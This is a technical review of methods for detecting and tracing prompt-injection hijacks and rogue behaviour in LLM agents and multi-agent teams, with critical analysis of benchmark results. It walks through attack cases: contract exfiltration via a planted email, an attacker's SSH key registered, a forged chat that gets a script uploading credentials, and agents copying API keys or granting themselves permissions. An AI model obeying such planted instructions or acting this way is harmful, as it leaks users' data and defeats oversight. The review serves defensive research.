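| Full hijack | 450 | 90.2% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.998 |
| Partial hijack | 208 | 11.1% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.964 |
| Delayed execution | 117 | 17.1% | 93.2% | 94.9% | 0.936 |

The baseline works when a long series of hijacked steps leaves plenty of evidence, but it misses most attacks that corrupt only one or two steps. It also flags 17% of injections that the agent resisted, because the suspicious words are still in the log.

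Pinjari and Saint-Germain attribute DriftNet's advantage over the baseline to reading the steps in order. The comparison can't establish this, because DriftNet also reads the full text, while the baseline only counts a few things in it. Zavrak's best classifiers used text embeddings and ignored order. Comparing DriftNet with a classifier of that kind, trained on AgentDrift, would better test how much the order adds.

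The localisation scores also benefit from how regular the data is. The injection arrives at step 3 in 91% of full hijacks and at step 2 in nearly all partial hijacks and delayed executions. Someone who knew only the pattern of each attack could name the correct entry point about 95% of the time. In four of the five domains, the invented names in a run often reveal its pattern.

The agent's thoughts make the task even easier. The prompts required an agent that resists an injection to explain why, and an agent that recovers from a partial hijack to name what was wrong. The explanations for resisting average 54 words. DriftNet takes all these explanations as input, and its perfect score on resisted injections may depend on them. Real agents don't always explain themselves, and the results don't show how DriftNet would perform on logs without readable reasoning.

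### Confident errors

DriftNet made most of its errors with high confidence. It gave 11 of the 12 missed attacks a probability below 0.12, and 12 of the 14 false alarms a probability above 0.99. Moving the threshold would therefore fix almost none of the errors. An operator who investigates the highest scores first would also find false alarms near the top. Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend recalibrating the probabilities on separate data before using them to rank alerts.

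The false alarms came mostly from web and coding agents. Ordinary browsing involves outside links, which also appear in attacks, and routine jobs such as applying a security patch or cleaning up files can look like an intruder's work.

Eight of the 12 misses were delayed executions, although these make up only 15% of the attacks. In 11 misses, the hijacked action, such as freezing a card or moving an email to a folder, stayed inside the user's own systems, so none of the four added numbers revealed it.

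In nine of the misses, the observation labelled as the injection point contains no readable instruction, so a person reading the log couldn't have found the entry point either. The observation looks like a routine tool result, and the agent then does something unrelated to the user's task. These are probably errors in the data, where Llama labelled the step as an attack but left out the attack it was supposed to write.

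Leaving out these nine runs would raise recall to 99.6%, but that correction would be wrong because Pinjari and Saint-Germain read all 26 errors and do not describe a similar check of the 763 attacks that DriftNet caught. If some of those also lack an instruction, DriftNet must have flagged them for another reason, perhaps a habit in how Llama writes attacked runs. The nine cases also suggest that the labels are less reliable than the hand check implied, since an error rate of 0.4% would produce only about three wrong labels among the 775 attacked test runs.

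### Working backwards from a known bad action

Sometimes the operator already knows that something went wrong, because a file has disappeared or a customer has complained. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the action that went wrong and searches the log for its cause.

In their example, a user asks an agent to download a software release from a website and upload it to a GitHub repository. The release page contains a planted instruction. Between legitimate steps, the agent registers the attacker's SSH key (a credential for logging in), reads received emails, verifies the GitHub account and clears its working memory. If the investigation begins with the cleared memory, tracing the attack back reveals the key, which the operator can then revoke.

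Some of these calls share no data. Clearing the memory takes no arguments, for example, so a graph that follows identifiers or copied text can't link it to the web page. AgentTracer instead uses the agent's stated reasoning:

1. It finds the bad action in the log and takes everything from the preceding user request up to that point.
2. A language model reads the reasoning before each call to find out what prompted it. In the resulting graph, the nodes are the user's request and the items that the agent read or changed. Each edge is a successful tool call, running from the item that prompted it to the item it produced.
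3. AgentTracer works out what the request permits and compares each call's action, target and conditions with this. A knowledge base of 11 types of operation fills in the unstated steps, such as finding and reading a file before sending it.
4. Starting from the bad action, it follows unauthorised edges backwards until there are no more. If the path ends at outside content, such as a web page or an email, AgentTracer reports that content as the source. Otherwise it does not blame an injection, since the agent may simply have made a mistake.

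The third stage allows for requests that depend on outside content. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the file may supply the payee and the amount but can't add new tasks. Agent-Sentry often blocked legitimate requests of this kind.

Yao and colleagues built their test data by running attacks from two existing benchmarks, AgentDyn and InjecAgent, and keeping the logs of those that succeeded. They mixed these with five months of ordinary logs containing 1,800 requests and 9,000 tool calls, then traced 300 attacks from each benchmark.

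| | AgentDyn | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks recognised as injections | 98.7% | 96.0% |
| Exact entry point found | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| Attack steps recovered | 89.2% | 91.3% |
| Recovered steps that belonged to the attack | 91.1% | 96.0% |

AgentTracer missed about a tenth of the attack steps, which matters if the registration of the SSH key is among them. In a comparison on 100 attacks, it found the entry point in 94%, compared with 76% for AgentArmor, the best rival, and 70% for Codex, a general-purpose agent. Yao and colleagues had to rebuild some of the rival systems from their published descriptions, so those systems' scores may be too low.

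On another 100 attacks, the full system found 91% of entry points. This fell to 74% when Yao and colleagues linked the calls by order alone, and to 64% when a language model judged directly whether each call departed from the request. Spelling out what the user had permitted therefore helped even more than the graph. When a language model searched all the logs, including the large volume of ordinary ones, it still found 89% of entry points but used 51% more tokens (the units of text a model processes).

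These figures are lower than DriftNet's 98.7%, but the tasks are very different. AgentTracer starts from an action already known to be bad, while DriftNet has to detect that an attack took place. On the other hand, AgentTracer's logs come from agents that actually carried out the attacks, while DriftNet's are synthetic logs generated by a model.

Yao and colleagues also checked 100 logs without injections. AgentTracer wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate calls (3.5%) as unauthorised. Another 25 calls did depart from the user's request. An operator might well investigate one of these calls, and AgentTracer could then wrongly trace it to a harmless web page the agent had read earlier. Yao and colleagues didn't trace any such cases, so it is unknown how often this would happen. The method also depends on logged reasoning, which may not reflect why the agent acted.

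### When the agent itself goes wrong

An agent can also take harmful actions without any planted instruction. There is then no source to distrust, but the operator still needs to know at which step the harmful behavior began. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) marks this step in the runs of coding agents. In one of the incidents behind the benchmark, an agent copied API keys to an outside server during a data migration.

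StepShield contains 9,429 trajectories based on 127 incident patterns. GPT-4o and Claude 3 wrote the trajectories, with instructions to make each one turn harmful at a randomly chosen step. This avoids the fixed positions in AgentDrift. But StepShield marks only the first harmful step, so it can't be used to test whether a detector finds all the actions that need undoing.

The benchmark's main purpose is to measure timing. If the first harmful step is s_r and the detector's first alarm comes at step s_d, the early intervention rate is the share of detected rogue runs in which

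s_r ≤ s_d ≤ s_r + 3

The intervention gap is the average of s_d − s_r. If an agent turns harmful at step 8, an alarm at step 9 counts as early and one at step 13 as late. An alarm at step 4 gets no credit because the agent had done nothing harmful yet. All three would count as successes under ordinary recall.

Felicia and colleagues tested several detectors on 108 rogue runs and 108 clean ones, based on incident patterns that they hadn't used in development.

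| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate | Early intervention rate | Intervention gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text-matching rules | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | −5.0 steps |
| Language-model judge (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | −0.4 steps |

The rules caught 86% of rogue runs, but on average they raised the alarm five steps before anything harmful happened. Their timing was no better than picking a step at random, which would score 0.24, so their high recall is little evidence that they recognised the harmful action. The judge did much better, though it did less well on agents that gave themselves extra permissions, where its early intervention rate was 0.72.

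The judge's advantage shrank on a larger set of 639 rogue runs and 639 clean ones. Its recall was 62% and its early intervention rate was 0.59. Multiplying the two gives the share of all rogue runs it caught in time, which was 37%, down from 85% on the small set. Its false-alarm rate on the large set was 36.4%, about twice the rules' 18.6%.

Felicia and colleagues prefer the smaller set because they developed the rules on incident patterns that also appear in the larger one. This overlap could explain why the rules raised fewer false alarms on the larger set, but not why a judge trained on neither set did so much worse. The 0.89 is therefore best treated as a favourable result from a small test.

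The judge also did worse on longer runs. On the larger set, its early intervention rate fell from 0.71 for runs of three to eight steps to 0.47 for runs of 15 to 20. AgentDrift has no runs longer than 11 steps, so DriftNet's scores don't show whether it would also do worse on longer runs.

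## Finding a compromised agent among several

When several agents share a task, the agent that takes the harmful step may not be the one that read the injection. To prevent a repeat, the operator has to find out where the instruction entered the group and which agents passed it on.

### How an injection spreads

Suppose the email assistant is now a team of four agents. A reader opens messages, a coordinator assigns work, a document agent finds files and a sender writes emails. The reader opens the supplier's message and includes the planted instruction in its report as an ordinary request for the contract. The coordinator gets the contract from the document agent and tells the sender to email it. The document agent and the sender have each followed a normal request from the coordinator, and neither has read the supplier's message.

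A detector could flag the reader as a compromised agent, or its report as a malicious message. It could also flag the whole path from the supplier's email to the outgoing email, which helps when no single message looks harmful. The choice of what to flag affects what the operator does next. Isolating the sender would stop this email, but the reader could still pass on the next injection.

An instruction can be more effective when it comes from another agent. In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took injections from the InjecAgent benchmark that had failed against GPT-4o-mini. They had attacker agents pass the hidden instructions on to other agents, some of which also ran on GPT-4o-mini. In the GPT-4o-mini groups, the share of agents behaving maliciously rose from 3–4% before the discussion to 26–48% after three rounds of messages, depending on how the agents were connected.

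Attacks often spread further in densely connected groups. In one test, attackers argued for wrong answers to commonsense questions in groups running on DeepSeek-V3. The share of agents giving wrong answers rose from about 24% to 55% in a chain and 63% in a tree. It reached 74% in a star, where every agent is linked to a central one, and 76% in a randomly connected network. In the GPT-4o-mini test, though, the random network had the smallest rise.

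### SentinelAgent: agents, messages and paths

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that checks agents, messages and paths. Before a run, the monitor uses the agents' configuration to build a static interaction graph, whose edges show which agents may exchange messages and which tools they may call. During the run, it builds a dynamic graph of the actual interactions, in which each edge can include the message, the tool's arguments and response, and the agent's reasoning.

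If the reader called the email tool directly, the dynamic graph would contain an edge that is missing from the static one. The contract attack uses only permitted edges, so SentinelAgent also has to examine their content. It does this in three stages:

1. **Node status.** Rules check whether an agent has permission for its actions. Granite Guardian, a safety model from IBM, looks for jailbreaks in prompts and for invented or unsuitable tool calls.
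2. **Edge status.** LlamaFirewall, an open-source guardrail system, checks whether the messages between nodes still fit the task.
3. **Attack paths.** SentinelAgent compares the run with a library of risky paths. If it finds a match, it repeats the first two checks with a lower threshold for raising an alarm. If these still find nothing, it refers the run to a person.

A language model drafts the library from the agents' roles, tools and permissions, and security experts then revise it. SentinelAgent does not treat every path outside the predicted normal ones as an attack, because He and colleagues think this would cause too many false alarms.

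### What the two case studies demonstrate

The first case study is an email assistant with three agents. A classifier sorts incoming messages, a summariser notifies the user about important ones and a responder answers the rest. In one attack, an email posing as an HR notice contained a link to a malicious website and asked the recipient to forward the email to another address. The responder forwarded it. In the other attack, the sender asked what the user was doing at that moment. The responder checked the calendar and revealed that the user had dinner plans with his wife that evening.

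Both attacks follow the same paths as legitimate replies, so SentinelAgent has to detect them from the messages and tool calls. The SentinelAgent paper lists the step from classifier to responder as a deviation, but that step is part of the normal reply workflow, so an alarm based on it would also flag ordinary replies. The responder's instructions contributed to the attacks by allowing it to forward emails "if necessary" and to explain when the user was busy.

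The second case study uses Magentic-One, a general-purpose system from Microsoft in which an orchestrator directs agents that read files, browse the web, and write and run code. The user asks the system to open a text file and process its contents. The file contains a claim that the only way to read it is to run it as a program, along with a forged conversation in which an agent asks whether the script is safe and the user says yes. The orchestrator then has an agent run the script, which uploads a settings file, a type of file that often contains passwords, to an outside server.

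In another run, the file described the script and the agents wrote it. The script crashed at first, so the orchestrator had the coding agent fix it. Two more runs used a web page instead of a file. The paper's main text describes this attack as instructions hidden in the user's query, but the published traces show agents hijacked by content they read.

He and colleagues report that SentinelAgent detected the attacks in both systems, but they give no detection rate, false-alarm rate or comparison with another detector. The published traces include what the agents did, but not SentinelAgent's alerts. The case studies show that the same kind of graph can represent two quite different systems, and they provide examples of attacks that span several agents.

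The six published attack traces can't establish how often SentinelAgent would catch a new attack or interrupt harmless work. The sample is small, and the researchers who created the traces also set up the library of attack paths. Even if SentinelAgent had caught six out of six randomly chosen attacks, its true recall could be as low as about 61%.

### G-Safeguard: a classifier for agents

G-Safeguard treats finding compromised agents as a classification problem. After each round of discussion, it builds a graph in which each node holds an embedding of one agent's replies and each edge holds an embedding of the messages between two agents. A graph neural network then updates each node using the messages its agent received and the nodes of the agents that sent them.

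Here is one round for the four-agent email team, with a single number for each node and edge. The node's number h measures how far the agent's replies depart from the user's task. The edge's number e measures how strongly a message pushes for the contract to leave the company. A simple update rule is

new hᵢ = 0.5 × hᵢ + 0.5 × mean of (hⱼ × eⱼᵢ) over the agents j that send messages to i

| Agent | Start | Incoming messages, h × e | After one round |
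|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 0.8 | None | 0.40 |
| Coordinator | 0.4 | From reader: 0.8 × 1.0; from document agent: 0 × 0 | 0.40 |
| Document agent | 0 | From coordinator: 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Sender | 0.2 | From coordinator: 0.4 × 0.8 | 0.26 |

The coordinator's number now reflects the reader's report. But after one round the reader and coordinator have the same number, so the numbers don't show where the attack began. A real network uses hundreds of numbers per agent, so it can learn to distinguish the two agents.

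G-Safeguard converts the final numbers into a probability that the agent is compromised. It trains on agents labelled as attackers or not, with the same cross-entropy loss as DriftNet but no class weights.

When G-Safeguard flags an agent, it removes that agent's outgoing edges, so the others don't receive its messages in the next round. The check comes at the end of a round, so an attacker can influence other agents before G-Safeguard removes its edges.

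### Assigned attackers and hijacked agents

Wang and colleagues gave some agents the role of attacker from the start, rather than letting ordinary agents read an injection and seeing which ones obeyed.

| Attack | Test material | What the attacker's prompt told it to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | CSQA (commonsense questions) and MMLU (exam questions) | Persuade the others to accept a supplied answer |
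| Prompt | GSM8K (school mathematics) | Contradict the others, even when they are right |
| Tool | InjecAgent | Find the instruction hidden in a tool's output and pass it on |
| Memory | PoisonRAG | Answer from supplied material, which contains errors, and convince the others |

The memory attack is the closest to a real hijack, because the prompt doesn't tell the agent that its material is false. It still tells the agent to convince the others. The next two detectors, BlindGuard and XG-Guard, use the same attack settings.

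A hijacked agent may be harder to detect than one assigned to attack. An assigned attacker argues for the wrong side throughout the discussion, so a classifier can learn to recognise its style of argument. The reader in the email team works normally until it opens the supplier's message, and then adds one harmful sentence to an otherwise accurate report. SentinelAgent's traces contain real hijacks, but the paper reports no detection rate, so none of the four papers measures how well a detector finds agents hijacked by something they read.

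### What G-Safeguard achieves

Wang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents and tested it with five models. They mainly report the attack success rate, which they define as the share of agents that behave maliciously or incorrectly. The rate includes ordinary mistakes, so it is above zero even before the discussion starts.

| Attack | Model and network | Before discussion | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, G-Safeguard |
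|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, CSQA | GPT-4o-mini, chain | 29% | 46% | 28% |
| Prompt, CSQA | DeepSeek-V3, random | 24% | 76% | 32% |
| Prompt, GSM8K | GPT-4o-mini, chain | 11% | 15% | 10% |
| Tool, InjecAgent | GPT-4o-mini, chain | 3% | 37% | 3% |
| Tool, InjecAgent | Claude 3.5 Haiku, chain | 6% | 21% | 29% |
| Memory, PoisonRAG | GPT-4o-mini, chain | 9% | 18% | 10% |

In most of these tests, G-Safeguard stopped nearly all of the spread. However, tool attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded more often with G-Safeguard than without it in all four kinds of network. According to the paper's abstract, G-Safeguard recovers over 40% of performance after prompt injection, but reductions that large occurred only with DeepSeek-V3. The average reduction was 21 percentage points on CSQA and 22 on MMLU.

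G-Safeguard also worked in larger groups. After training on groups of eight agents, it cut the attack success rate from 51% to 12% in a group of 65 and from 23% to 2% in a group of 80.

These figures measure how far an attack spreads, not how accurately G-Safeguard identifies attackers. Wang and colleagues report an identification accuracy above 80% for agents with varied roles in a framework called CAMEL. In the memory attack, most results for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were above 75%. If this accuracy counts every agent, and three of eight are attackers, a detector that flagged no agents would score 62.5%. The paper's results tables don't compare G-Safeguard with any other defence.

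### BlindGuard: training on clean conversations

*BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for labelled attackers. It describes each agent with an embedding of its own reply, an average embedding of its neighbours' replies and an average embedding of the whole group's replies. A small neural network combines these into a vector z.

BlindGuard trains only on clean conversations, so it has to create its own abnormal examples. It takes the embedding x of a normal reply and moves it in a random direction:

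x̃ = x + α‖x‖ × ε / ‖ε‖

Here ε is random noise and α = 0.8, so the embedding moves by 80% of its own length. Training then places normal agents close together and the altered ones far from them. This training uses no attack text, but 0.8 was the best of five values that Miao and colleagues tested on attacked conversations. Results were similar for values from 0.3 to 0.8 and much worse for extreme ones.

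In a new conversation with N agents, the anomaly score of agent i is

sᵢ = −(1/N) Σⱼ similarity(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Suppose three of four agents have a similarity of 0.9 with each other and 0.2 with the fourth, and each agent has a similarity of 1 with itself. The fourth agent scores −(1 + 3 × 0.2)/4 = −0.40, and the others score −(1 + 2 × 0.9 + 0.2)/4 = −0.75. The fourth scores highest, so it is the most likely attacker. This inference depends on most agents being honest. If an attack has misled most of the group, an agent that still gives the right answer could score highest.

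Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard on the same four kinds of network. Its AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.94 and was above 0.80 in 11 of 24 settings with GPT-4o-mini. It usually beat three general-purpose detectors of unusual nodes in graphs (DOMINANT, PREM and TAM). On tool attacks, however, DOMINANT or PREM matched or beat it in every network. G-Safeguard, which was trained on labelled examples of the attack, scored between 0.94 and 1.00.

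G-Safeguard lost this advantage on attacks it had not been trained on. After training on prompt attacks, its AUROC on memory attacks was only 0.60–0.64, compared with 0.73–0.79 for BlindGuard. When Miao and colleagues told attackers to imitate the reasoning behind the correct answer while arguing for a wrong one, BlindGuard's AUROC was 0.76–0.84, close to its 0.75–0.86 on the ordinary prompt attack.

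### Three attackers, three flags

The main test is easier than real use, because every conversation has exactly three attackers and every detector flags the three agents with the highest scores. In a clean conversation, this rule would isolate three uncompromised agents. Miao and colleagues also tried a fixed threshold, which doesn't require knowing the number of attackers. The threshold worked about as well in some networks, but in the random network the success rate of memory attacks rose from 9% to 15%. They don't report how many agents it would flag in a clean conversation.

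None of the four papers reports an F1 score for finding compromised agents, but BlindGuard's can probably be worked out. Nearly all of its AUROC values are multiples of 1/225. This is the step size that would result from scoring only the final flags, and not the full ranking, in 60 conversations with three attackers and five other agents. AUROC is then the average of recall r and the share of innocent agents left alone. Each missed attacker means one false alarm among the five innocent agents, so

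AUROC = [r + 1 − 0.6(1 − r)] / 2 = 0.2 + 0.8r

An AUROC of 0.80 for prompt attacks on CSQA in a chain would mean that BlindGuard found 75% of the attackers and wrongly flagged 15% of the other agents. Precision and F1 would also be 0.75, because the number of flags equals the number of attackers. Picking three agents at random would give an F1 of 0.375. These scores count agents, so they are not comparable with F1 scores that count whole runs.

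### XG-Guard: evidence in single words

An embedding of a whole reply can hide one harmful phrase in a long and otherwise normal message. To avoid this, XG-Guard, from *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), embeds both the whole reply and each token (a word or part of a word). It passes both through graph neural networks, then adds the original embeddings back so that averaging doesn't erase differences between neighbours. In the four-agent example, the reader agent and the coordinator both have 0.4 after averaging. Adding back their original values of 0.8 and 0.4 would give 1.2 and 0.8, so they could be told apart again.

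XG-Guard averages the agents' vectors to represent the theme of the conversation, and scores each agent by its distance from that theme. It trains on clean conversations by learning to match agents with the theme of their own conversation and not with that of another. The final score combines the standardised scores for whole replies and tokens:

S = S_reply + Cov(S_reply, S_token) × S_token

The covariance is positive when the two scores tend to rise together across agents. When they tend to move in opposite directions, it is negative, and the formula reverses the token scores before adding them. The reversal matters because a few strange tokens can pull the average theme towards the attackers. For tool attacks in a tree network, XG-Guard had an AUROC of 0.996 with this formula and 0.907 without any token scores. A simple average of the two scores gave 0.483, slightly worse than chance.

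Pan and colleagues compared the three defences using GPT-4o-mini agents. The table gives the range of AUROC across the chain, tree, star and random networks.

| Attack | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, CSQA | 0.98–1.00 | 0.75–0.84 | 0.87–0.91 |
| Prompt, MMLU | 0.98–1.00 | 0.81–0.84 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Prompt, GSM8K | 0.98–0.99 | 0.56–0.74 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Tool, InjecAgent | 0.98–1.00 | 0.80–0.94 | 0.99–1.00 |
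| Memory, PoisonRAG | 0.98–1.00 | 0.76–0.87 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Memory, CSQA | 0.95–0.96 | 0.71–0.78 | 0.91–0.96 |

XG-Guard performs nearly as well as G-Safeguard without using labelled attacks. For prompt attacks on CSQA, its AUROC was 0.87 in the chain and 0.898 in the tree, although the paper's text reports values above 0.90 in every setting. The test again has three attackers, and the detector flags three agents.

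The token scores can also show an operator which words led to an alarm. In two published examples, XG-Guard highlights phrases such as "find the personal details", but it sometimes highlights punctuation too. Pan and colleagues don't measure how often the highlighted words are the ones that matter. Token scores might help with the reader's single planted sentence in the email example, but the experiments with assigned attackers don't test this.

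G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and XG-Guard need only the agents' messages and a record of who sent them to whom. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) instead looks for compromised agents in the models' activations, the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes text. In principle, this could reveal a change that doesn't show in an agent's messages, but like other methods that examine a model's internals, it doesn't work through an ordinary API.

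### Catching the attacker and protecting the task

Better detection doesn't always mean that fewer agents go wrong. The next table gives AUROC, then the attack success rate after three rounds, for three settings from Pan and colleagues' experiments.

| Defence | Prompt attack, CSQA, random | Prompt attack, MMLU, tree | Memory attack, CSQA, chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 38% | – / 28% | – / 21% |
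| DOMINANT | 0.45 / 34% | 0.59 / 23% | 0.33 / 41% |
| BlindGuard | 0.75 / 25% | 0.81 / 18% | 0.71 / 12% |
| XG-Guard | 0.91 / 25% | 0.92 / 21% | 0.91 / 3% |
| G-Safeguard | 0.98 / 19% | 0.99 / 18% | 0.96 / 6% |

For the two prompt attacks, XG-Guard found more attackers than BlindGuard, but at least as many agents still gave wrong answers. This is probably partly because agents get some questions wrong even without an attacker, which no detector can fix. Small differences may also be due to chance.

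Isolating the wrong agents can make an attack more successful. In the memory attack, DOMINANT flagged mostly uncompromised agents, and the attack success rate nearly doubled. In the same kind of test by Miao and colleagues, DOMINANT had a similarly low AUROC (0.36), but the success rate fell from 27% to 19%. The size of this harm is therefore uncertain.

The accuracy of the group's final answer is another separate measure. Many of these groups decide by majority vote, so five agents can still give the right answer when two are wrong. Wang and colleagues found that without a defence, majority-vote accuracy on CSQA fell below 50% for some star and random networks running on DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.1.

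Isolating an agent also does less harm when the agents are voting, because the others can still answer the same question. The email team has only one reader, so if G-Safeguard cut the reader's outgoing edges, the coordinator would receive no further instructions from the supplier's message, but the user wouldn't get her summary either. For a team of specialists, blocking the harmful message or removing the planted sentence could preserve more of the task than isolating the agent. This requires a detector that can locate the attack within the agent's output.

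## Using a language model to judge the whole trajectory

A language model can read a trajectory much as a human investigator would. The operator gives it the user's task, the record of the run and a definition of harm. The model returns a verdict and, in some systems, the type of problem and the step where it began.

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses two prompts of this kind. With the first, the model classifies a run as "safe" or "unsafe". A run counts as safe if the agent encountered a planted instruction but refused or ignored it. The second lists categories of risk, and the model identifies where the problem came from, how the agent failed and what harm followed. Neither prompt requires the model to identify the step where the run went wrong.

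A perfect judge that also named the step would give these answers for the five invented runs of the email assistant.

| Invented run | Verdict | Source of the problem | First harmful step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | Safe | – | – |
| Assistant ignores the planted instruction | Safe | – | – |
| Assistant sends the contract to the attacker | Unsafe | Indirect prompt injection | `search_files` |
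| User wants her lawyer to have the contract | Safe | – | – |
| User wants a competitor to have the contract | Unsafe | Malicious user | `search_files` |

A judge may be able to tell these runs apart because it reads the user's request, the supplier's message and the recipient's address. It also doesn't need a fixed list of tools or a profile of the assistant's past work.

### Prompting a general model

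AlignmentCheck was an early detector of this type. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) presents it as an experimental part of Meta's open-source guardrail system. AlignmentCheck looks for departures from the user's stated goal in the agent's actions so far, while the agent is still working. In the email example, a search for contracts during a summary task would be a departure.

Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick, used without extra training, caught over 80% of hijacks on Meta's own benchmark, with a false-alarm rate below 4%. These May 2025 results are now mainly of historical interest. SentinelAgent later used LlamaFirewall to check messages between agents, and other researchers have since trained much smaller models to judge trajectories. AlignmentCheck is also poorly suited to detecting misuse, because it compares the agent's actions with the user's goal, and a misused agent may never depart from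 that goal.

### TrajAD: learning from damaged runs

Training a judge requires labelled trajectories. *TrajAD* creates them with a method called perturb-and-complete:

1. Take a successful run from AgentBank, a collection that covers reasoning, mathematics, coding, web browsing and simulated physical tasks.
2. Choose a step, usually away from the start, and damage it.
3. Have a language model write the rest of the run as if the mistake had really happened.
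4. Label the damaged step as the first error.

The resulting dataset has 63,484 trajectories, half normal and half anomalous. The labels need no human work because the step the program damaged is already known. In a check of 500 samples, people agreed with the labeled anomaly type in 96.2% and with the labeled step in 94.5%.

| Type of anomaly | Example of the damage |
|---|---|
| Task failure | The agent reasons wrongly or calls the wrong tool |
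| Process inefficiency | The agent finishes the task but repeats steps or takes a detour |
| Unwarranted continuation | The agent carries on after the task is finished or has become impossible |

All three are the agent's own errors, because TrajAD is meant to make agents more reliable by returning them to the point before a mistake to try again. The hijacked email run would look most like an inefficiency, since the user gets her summary after two unnecessary calls. A judge trained on this data might flag those calls, but it hasn't been trained to distinguish wasteful steps from theft.

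The trained judge, a version of Qwen3-4B, reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for normal and anomalous runs) of 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model with only a prompt. Exact localisation, which requires the right step number and a description of the error that overlaps with the reference text, rose from 5.5% to 53.8%. In early tests, models had scored about 71.5% on localisation, often by guessing the step number without identifying the fault. The overlap measure compares characters rather than meaning, so it may favour a judge that has learned the reference wording.

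Detection carried over well to a new kind of task. Macro-F1 on the simulated physical tasks was 83.1% when they were left out of training and 83.8% when they were included. Localisation fell more, from 52.5% to 38.3%. All the prompted models in the comparison had eight billion parameters or fewer, so the results show that training helps a small judge, but not whether it beats prompting a frontier model.

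### AgentDoG: naming the cause and the harm

*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, uses training data that includes attacks. Its generator selects one of eight risk sources, one of 14 ways for the agent to fail and one of ten harms. For the hijacked email run, these would be indirect prompt injection, unauthorised disclosure and harm to privacy. The generator also selects whether the agent succumbs to the risk or handles it safely, then writes a matching run. The dataset has over 100,000 trajectories and draws on about 10,000 tools.

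AgentDoG comes in three sizes, from four to eight billion parameters. One set of models gives a safe or unsafe verdict, and another gives the three labels. To find the steps behind an action, a separate method measures how much each step raises the action's probability:

Δᵢ = ln p(action | steps 1 to i) − ln p(action | steps 1 to i−1)

Suppose a model puts the probability of the email to the attacker at 0.01 before reading the supplier's message and 0.40 afterwards. The message then scores ln 40, or about 3.7. In a published example with a job applicant's CV, the method picks out a planted sentence claiming that the applicant has already passed an automated check. The evidence is a few such cases, with no accuracy measurement. The probabilities also came from AgentDoG's own model, so the scores may not reflect what influenced the agent if it runs on a different model.

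On an early 500-run version of ATBench, the four-billion-parameter AgentDoG had an F1 of 93.0% and GPT-5.2 had 90.7%. On the current 1,000-run version, their scores are 71.1% and 71.8%. The new runs are probably harder, because they are longer and the harm often comes several turns after its cause. GPT-5.2 was also one of four models that voted on the early version's labels, which would have raised its score there. AgentDoG's training data and both versions of the benchmark come from closely related generators, which could have made the early test easier for AgentDoG but wouldn't explain the similar fall for GPT-5.2.

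### What the 76.7% on ATBench measures

ATBench has 1,000 synthetic trajectories, 503 safe and 497 unsafe, averaging nine turns. The generator made safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario. In some long runs, the agent gains a permission or saves information early, and the danger arises only when it uses this later.

The initial labels came from the generator's plan for each run. After rules and a language model filtered out faulty runs, five members of the research team checked all 1,000. Two reviewed each run independently, and a third settled disagreements. The reviewers changed only five safe or unsafe verdicts but made 165 corrections to the more detailed labels. In a separate test on 50 unsafe runs, human annotators matched the final label for the source of the risk 85% of the time and the label for how the agent failed 67% of the time.

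GPT-5.4 had the best F1 of 17 models at detecting unsafe runs, at 76.7%. Unsafe runs include harm from misinformation and the agent's own mistakes as well as attacks, so the score doesn't measure detection of prompt injection alone. The last column below is calculated from the published recall and accuracy.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.5% | 87.1% | 76.7% | 40% |
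| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.1% | 73.8% | 75.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.3% | 71.0% | 74.9% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.6% | 79.3% | 71.8% | 41% |
| AgentDoG (4B) | 59.2% | 88.9% | 71.1% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Guard | 40.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1% |
| Flagging every run | 49.7% | 100% | 66.4% | 100% |

GPT-5.4's F1 was only ten points higher than that of a rule that flags everything. Gemini 3 Flash had a slightly lower F1 than GPT-5.4 but raised fewer than half as many false alarms, and many operators would prefer it for that reason. Zavrak's GraphSAGE, trained on other ATBench runs, had lower recall and more false alarms than either Gemini model on nearly the same data.

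Qwen3-Guard missed almost everything because it looks for prohibited content in the last response of a chat, and an email containing a contract has no violent or obscene text. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a test of command-line agents. On a set of especially successful attacks, chat-safety classifiers cut the success rate only from 58% to 44%.

### StepGuard: the same history, a different action

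A judge that flags 40% or more of safe runs may be reacting to the presence of danger, regardless of what the agent did about it. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, address this with training runs that share a history and then diverge. For the email assistant, one group could contain:

- A run in which the assistant reads the planted instruction and searches for the contract.
- A run with the same opening in which it refuses to follow the instruction.
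- A run with the same opening in which it recognises the danger and finishes the summary safely.
- A separate, harmless run that uses the same tools.

The first three teach the judge to look at the action, because the supplier's message is identical in each. The fourth discourages it from treating `send_email` as suspicious in itself.

StepGuard is also a version of Qwen3-4B. It can judge a finished run or check a proposed action before the agent carries it out. It outputs a verdict and a risk category, and for unsafe runs it can also identify the unsafe step and explain the problem. After training on 3,000 examples, it flagged too many safe cases as unsafe, with 91.1% accuracy on unsafe cases and 69.3% on safe ones.

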